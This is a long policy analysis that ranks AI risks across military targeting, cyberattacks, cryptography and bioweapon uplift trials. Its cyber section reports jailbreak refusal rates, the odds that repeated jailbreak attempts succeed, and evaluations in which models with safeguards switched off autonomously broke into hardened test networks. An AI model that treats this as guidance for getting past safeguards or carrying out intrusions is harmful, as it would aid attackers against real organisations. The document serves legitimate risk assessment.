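The best-known account of nominal approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army had checked a sample and knew that about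 10% of the results were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone listed.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Because the officers spoke anonymously, outsiders cannot easily test their account, and outsiders cannot test the army's either. Both sides agree that a human made the final decision but disagree about how much examination came before it, which only internal records could settle.

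The broadest claim about AI targeting in Ukraine comes from Palantir, which sells the software. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in early 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting there. Ukrainian developers have been more cautious about letting software find targets on its own. One developer, named Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

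The same article cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, showing that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, but even a system that identified every building correctly might not detect who was inside.

### Iran in 2026 and the school at Minab

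The numbers from the Iran war are much larger. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 American targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* credits Maven with supporting almost all of the American strikes, though "supporting" could include strikes on sites that analysts had listed decades earlier.

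The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war went on. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, some of the strikes endangered civilians for little military advantage.

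Journalists have given conflicting accounts of how much AI contributed to the strike on the Minab school. The building had once belonged to the Iranian naval base next door. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had preliminarily blamed outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation recounted by The Decoder, an analyst had spotted changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.

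Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people for the error. They argued that AI would have been unlikely to make it, since satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.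 The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left a wrong entry in a database, software included it in a list of recommendations, and other people approved the list without checking the entry. AI did not create the error, but it seems to have helped it pass quickly through a process with too few checks.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Its officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. Nobody has shown otherwise in this case, but the officials' answer does not establish whether the human decision included a real check.

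### Could the same software protect civilians?

Civilians also die when tired or frightened people make mistakes without any AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Software could compare old and new images of every building on a target list and look up each address on public maps, work that no team of analysts could finish in a day.

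Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that go unchallenged. AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up these errors. A tool could instead look for reasons a target might be wrong, but Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a civilian use. However, it cannot correct outdated entries in the official databases.

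These changes make the protective argument more plausible, but they are not yet evidence that fewer civilians die. Shabibi looked for such evidence in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose afterwards. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the US military has not revealed which strikes used it, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

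Staff cuts make the Iranian case similarly hard to interpret. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. According to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026), Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school site before the strike. A larger team might have caught the mistake even with Maven running at full speed, so restoring it may be a cheaper remedy than redesigning the software.

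One side may also be measuring mistakes per strike while the other measures total mistakes. If better software cut the share of wrong targets from 5% to 1% at the headquarters that considers 1,000 targets a day, hurried reviewers who catch 20% of them would let through eight a day instead of forty. About 0.8% of strikes would then be mistakes, slightly less than the 1% under the slow, careful process, but the slow process made only one mistake a day. Whether the faster process is an improvement depends on whether the extra strikes shorten the war enough to save other lives.

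### Outside the rules on autonomous weapons

Maven falls outside the UN talks on autonomous weapons because a commander approves the targets it recommends, even if the approval takes only a few seconds. A treaty that required a human to approve every attack would have permitted the Minab strike as the Pentagon describes it. At a hearing in September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

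Other rules leave similar gaps. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The Pentagon's special approval process for autonomy covers weapons, but not software like Maven that advises the people who use them. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy is broad enough to include decision support, but it is voluntary.

The ordinary law of war applies whatever software a commander uses. It requires forces to distinguish civilian from military objects and to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take those precautions. A UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have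 made a more convincing case. All three reached their views without needing a special law on AI.

The law covers the routine that leads up to a strike in much less detail. It does not specify how old an image may be, how many targets one person may review in an hour, or whether the software must keep a record that investigators can examine. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. Commanders would probably resist a pause mid-campaign, since it could give the enemy time to recover, but they would find it harder to object to an audit of records they already hold.

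The autonomous weapons talks are already slow. If they were extended to decision support, negotiators would also struggle to define what they were regulating, because almost any software that handles military information can influence targeting. A government that wants quicker results can write requirements for dated evidence, second sources and records into its own procedures.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

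Companies can also set limits through their contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. The Iran war began two days later, with Claude still inside Maven.

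On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon then ordered it removed within 180 days. Klare reports that OpenAI and other companies agreed to take Anthropic's place.

Both sides had a serious argument. Elected governments and their courts are supposed to decide what armed forces may do, and a general can hardly rely on a supplier that might object to a lawful mission. On the other hand, there is little law on military AI, and a company may understand better than its customer where its model is unreliable. If a company refuses to sell for a certain purpose, the government can also still buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did.

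The dispute had little to do with the kind of AI use involved at Minab. Anthropic's two prohibitions covered autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Neither would have stopped an officer from approving a target on Maven's list, so the contract had much the same gap as the UN talks.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a national-security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was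 part of that risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

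## Ranking by present harm: AI in cyberattacks

An offensive cyber operation means breaking into, disrupting or stealing from computer systems without permission. Criminals and state hackers did this long before AI, so the relevant harm is the extra damage AI makes possible. Officials can date this damage more closely than harm from military targeting, because victims report break-ins to regulators and laboratories regularly publish tests of what AI models can do. Governments can use these dates to estimate roughly how much time they have between the first warning of a danger and the harm itself, which affects every ranking.

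### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

An attacker has to find a weakness in a system, get in, work through the network to something valuable, and steal it or lock the owner out. Much of this is patient searching with many failures, which suits AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run in large numbers.

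Cheaper attacks can do a lot of damage even if they are no cleverer. Suppose breaking into a small company would earn a criminal $40,000, but only one try in 100 succeeds, so each try is worth $400 on average. If a skilled team charges $5,000 per try, the criminal will look for richer victims. But if an AI agent can make the same try for $200, the small company becomes worth attacking, and so do thousands of others like it. This fits the forecast in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

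Defenders can also use AI to search for flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". For example, he said the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports both remarks.

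For now, attackers probably still gain more from AI than defenders do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued this in September. Defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal can point an unreliable agent at a thousand companies and lose little when it fails, but a hospital that lets one change its network settings could disconnect its own wards.

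### From a small test network to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had beaten before.

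Those networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the builders had planted a weak path for models to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted path. The aim, according to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to test whether models could find their own route through such a network.

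Two of OpenAI's models could. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
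| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them extra access. The lack of a security team may matter most. The NCSC describes the AI-driven attacks it sees as "noisy", so alert defenders might well notice an agent during a 15-hour intrusion. AISI has not shown whether the models could hide from defenders or finish before they reacted.

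The missing safeguards matter a great deal for a criminal with an ordinary account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can keep trying, and if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten requests would give about a 59% chance of at least one answer. But an intrusion takes many steps, and repeated attempts should also raise the chance of getting caught, because OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk.

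Another test suggests that the jump in ability was not limited to one simulated network. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the challenges, so its perfect score on Zero Energy is a poor guide to how it would do against every target.

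The range took five months to build, but after a perfect score, AISI can no longer use success rates on it to tell whether the next model is better. AISI could still compare times and costs, but it needs networks with active defenders to find out what the models cannot yet do. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends testing against active defenders.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

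On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agents built for legitimate security testing. The attackers combined these tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin adds that one such tool was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

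Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count is not enough to tell how many would have happened without it. A single break-in at a company that stores data for others could also produce many reports.

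On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). About a month earlier, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) had warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. The two agencies may have meant different things, since a campaign can target a power company without cutting off its electricity supply. Even so, a planner who took "within two years" to mean two years of safety would have been mistaken.

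Other evidence suggests that AI has changed less than these warnings imply. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It gave no figure for the size of the rise. Martin reports that when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed login details. On this evidence, a government worried about AI attacks should mostly pay for basic security work it should already have done, such as installing updates and removing old passwords.

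The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) a week after describing the attacks as familiar. The two posts are compatible because the November one concerned attacks that criminals had carried out, while the December one responded to what models had done on Zero Energy. An official ranking risks strictly by present harm would give more weight to the November post, but one deciding what to prepare for next year would need both.

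Attackers have apparently not exploited most of the software flaws recorded in 2026, which is another reason for calm. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI but finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

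Although the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, the number has grown because more flaws are being recorded. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of 2026's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. Neither number measures harm directly, because criminals may use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand. VulnCheck's figure is good evidence against the fear that attackers would exploit every flaw AI uncovered, but weaker evidence that the danger has stayed the same.

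### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the others may be recent or minor, and maintainers may have repaired some without anyone updating the ledger, but the backlog is still large.

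Repairing software flaws still depends on people. A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a correction and check that it does not break anything else. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the new version. Suppose a small team can fix ten flaws a month and researchers used to report eight. If AI raises the number of reports to forty, thirty go into the backlog every month. Hiring a second team of the same size would still leave twenty a month.

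Finding existing flaws does not in itself make software less safe, but attackers can run similar searches. Publishing a fix also helps attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. If a programme finds flaws quickly but users install the fixes slowly, some users can be worse off for a few weeks, though they should be safer once they update.

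If a company removes one intruder but leaves part of the damage in place, the next attacker may have less work to do. RAND observed an AI model that used the progress another model had made in attacking the same system, which saved it time and money. A ministry that wants to reduce harm quickly might therefore get more from paying maintainers and incident-response staff than from funding another tool that finds flaws.

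### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects banking, private messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They told the US government before the public. They say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

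Other reports give grounds for both alarm and reassurance. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that the British agency judged the discovery new and valid and confirmed that it concerns algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

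Responding to a weakness in an algorithm is much easier before anyone depends on it, as an earlier case shows. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), and nothing had to be replaced because no one had deployed it.

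Replacing cryptography already in use takes far longer, because engineers have to find every device and program that contains it. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, yet they moved their own switch up only to the first half of 2027. A hospital or water company with older equipment will probably need more time.

Cryptographers planning for quantum computers use a simple rule to decide when to start. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to safer cryptography, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old kind. If

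*x + y > z*,

the organisation is already late. Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, a hospital needs three years to switch, and the old cryptography will hold for eight. Records sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 13, but an attacker who copied them in encrypted form could read them in year 8. The harm would begin with the copying, long before anyone could detect a break.

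Outsiders cannot confidently apply the rule to the December findings because they do not know *z*. Also, if the weaknesses affect only digital signatures, old recordings would reveal nothing. Warnings like this are the hardest to rank by present harm, because no damage has been documented, yet the companies, the NSA and the British agency all treat the problem as real.

### How much warning governments had

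If the April test was the warning and the harm began with the rise in September, governments had about five months to respond. Counting from earlier or later warnings gives a different figure. AISI had seen models progress from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. In November 2025 it estimated that their cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, said that AI would transform cyber operations within months rather than years.

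| Warning | Months before September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models begin to complete expert-level tasks (April 2025 at the earliest) | Up to 17 |
| AISI estimates a doubling time of eight months (November 2025) | 10 |
| A model first completes The Last Ones (April 2026) | 5 |
| The Five Eyes agencies issue their warning (June 2026) | 3 |

The warnings became more specific and official over time. Few finance ministries would have released much money in 2025 just because a model had solved some expert puzzles. By June the case for spending was much stronger, but only three months remained.

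April may also be the wrong starting point for the attacks that followed. Many of the attackers used open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that these trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, roughly matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, neither of which had ever finished The Last Ones. If attackers relied on models of that standard, models that failed the test were already good enough to cause harm, and a government that waited for one to pass had set its threshold too high. This remains uncertain because some attackers may have used stronger models through resold access.

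Confirming the harm took even longer. On 22 September Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes, and on 3 November experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said its "marked rise" had begun in September. These statements are about slightly different things, since AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays level. But an official who waited for the NCSC to confirm the trend would have learned of it more than two months after it began.

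Suppose a hospital group needs nine months to replace its most vulnerable systems. If it started in April 2026, at the first specific warning, it would finish in January 2027 and be exposed for four months after the attacks increased. If it waited for the announcement of 24 November, it would finish in late August 2027 and be exposed for about eleven months. The earlier start would cut the exposure by nearly two-thirds.

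AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Its 8 December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that an open-weight model whose parameters became public in November performed about as well as a closed model from June. The next gap may have begun in mid-November, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. If it also lasts four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. That pattern may not hold, since AISI warned in July that open-weight developers might not repeat the latest jumps, and neither model in the December comparison completed its hardest range.

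This record is evidence against waiting until a risk materialises, but it is only one case. Analysts picked out the April warning after the attacks had increased, and a fair test would also count the warnings about AI that no harm followed. A government that acted on every such warning would soon run out of staff. The resources wasted on a false alarm therefore matter as much as the length of the interval. Little is wasted on software updates, backups and better passwords, because they also protect against human attackers, so governments had little reason to wait for proof before pressing for them.

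Noticing late is also less serious with cyberattacks, because most victims can recover. The same two-month delay would do far more harm if an engineered disease had been spreading in the meantime.

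## Ranking by accessibility: what AI puts within terrorists' reach

Officials who rank AI risks by accessibility start from the concern that terrorists may be harder to deter than states. A government can threaten or bargain with a nuclear-armed state, which has cities to lose, leaders who usually want to stay in power, and diplomats who can sign a treaty. A terrorist cell may hold no territory, its members may expect to die, and the police may not identify it until after the attack. If officials cannot count on deterring an attack such as a deliberate outbreak, they have to keep the means of carrying it out beyond terrorists' reach.

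They also have to do it early, because nobody can collect every copy of a file once thousands of people have downloaded it. That makes such files harder to eliminate than missiles, which two states can agree to dismantle.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that draws the same contrast. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other governments have to rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme. Some armed groups are exceptions because they govern territory and depend on local supporters, so they have something to lose.

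### Attempts, success and harm

The expected harm from terrorists using a weapon is *N × s × h*, where *N* is the number of serious attempts, *s* is the chance that each one succeeds and *h* is the harm a success does. Officials may also want to know the chance of at least one success. If the attempts are independent, it is

*1 − (1 − s)ᴺ*.

Suppose fifty people try to carry out a mass-casualty attack and each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding. The chance that all fifty fail is 0.998 to the 50th power, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one success. If AI doubled both the number of attackers and their chance of success, to a hundred attackers with a 0.4% chance each, the chance of at least one success would rise to 33%, even though each attacker would still fail 99.6% of the time.

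Researchers would need a trial with more than 20,000 participants to reliably detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%. A small trial that finds no difference therefore cannot rule out a change that would matter a great deal to a government.

AI could raise *N* by convincing more people that they could carry out an attack. It could raise *s* by explaining difficult steps, spotting mistakes and helping with planning. It has less influence on *h*, which depends mostly on the weapon, although it could help an attacker who would have used a simple weapon try a deadlier one.

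That last effect could also save lives, because an amateur who attempts a project beyond their skill because of a chatbot may do less harm than they would with a knife. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway, using the nerve agent sarin, killed 13 people.

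Chatbot companies also keep records. If AI doubles an attacker's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.4%, but those records let police stop half of the attackers in time, the chance falls back to 0.2%.

The assumption that attackers succeed or fail independently also matters. If a hundred attackers rely on the same model and get the same bad advice, they may all fail. Their chances could all improve at once when the next version corrects the mistake.

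### Weapons compared by access and harm

The weapons that small groups can obtain most easily are generally not the ones that could kill the most people:

| Tool | Ease of access for a small group | Possible harm from one success |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | Very easy; many are free to download | Mostly lost money and disrupted services; deaths are possible if hospitals or power supplies fail |
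| Drones | Easy; shops sell civilian models | Usually few deaths, but more in a coordinated attack |
| Explosives | Moderate; attackers have used them for over a century | Usually up to dozens of deaths, occasionally hundreds |
| Chemical weapons | Hard; governments control many of the materials | Dozens to hundreds of deaths, possibly thousands |
| Biological weapons | Hard, and probably hardest for diseases that spread between people | Few deaths in most cases, but millions if a contagious disease escaped control |

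These are rough judgements, and a group's skill can matter more than the category of weapon. Islamic State was using modified drones against Iraqi and American forces in 2017, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), long before chatbots could have helped. The table omits nuclear weapons because the material for them is scarce and closely guarded, and better advice does not change that.

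A strict ranking by accessibility would put cyber tools and drones first. People who put engineered pandemics first are combining accessibility with the size of the harm. They argue that AI may be moving the worst weapon in the table from nearly impossible to difficult.

### What trials with novices have found

Researchers use *uplift* to mean the extra ability that AI gives a person beyond what other available tools provide. They usually measure it by giving one group AI and the internet and another group only the internet, then comparing how well the groups do.

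Early studies found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild gain, too small to be statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, attack plans written with AI were not significantly more viable than plans written without it. Both studies used models that are now very old.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could outperform 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to get results in a laboratory.

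Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest trial of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a harmless virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

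Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

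When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If fifty attackers each had a 0.2% chance of success and AI multiplied it by 1.4, the chance of at least one success would rise from 9.5% to about 13%. The ends of the range would give about 7% and 23%, so on this evidence AI might make an attack slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

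The range is wide partly because so few people finished. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the researchers had planned for even higher rates. The trial also left out much of an attacker's work, since participants got a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire the materials or join the tasks into one project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

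Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that some had failed because they used materials and methods that could not have worked, partly because the models had given bad advice. Many people had instead taken the result as evidence that *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing, was the main barrier. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to choose the right materials, but only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, rather than the 12 in 56, or 21%, that had suggested clumsy laboratory work was to blame.

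The 29 may already have been more capable than the others, so 41% could overstate how well the rest would have done with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Better advice could raise everyone's chances. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence that current models are safe, and a new trial would be much more useful than further debate about the old one.

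Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that carried out this reanalysis with RAND, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on inexperience to protect them. Yet about 94% of the participants failed to finish the core tasks even when given a laboratory, so inexperience still seems to stop most people. It is far less certain whether it would stop a patient team with some training.

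AI helps novices much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of security-relevant biology problems. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

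Trials with novices may also be testing the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that someone with basic university training can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Such people need less help to become dangerous, although there are far fewer of them.

Amazon tested planning for a wider range of weapons. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used a model from the start, some used only public tools, and others wrote a plan with public tools and revised it with the model a day later. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

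The experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological attacks, which use radiation to harm people or contaminate an area. The participants built nothing, so even a convincing plan might not have produced a working weapon. Still, a company that had tested only for biological weapons would have missed this gain.

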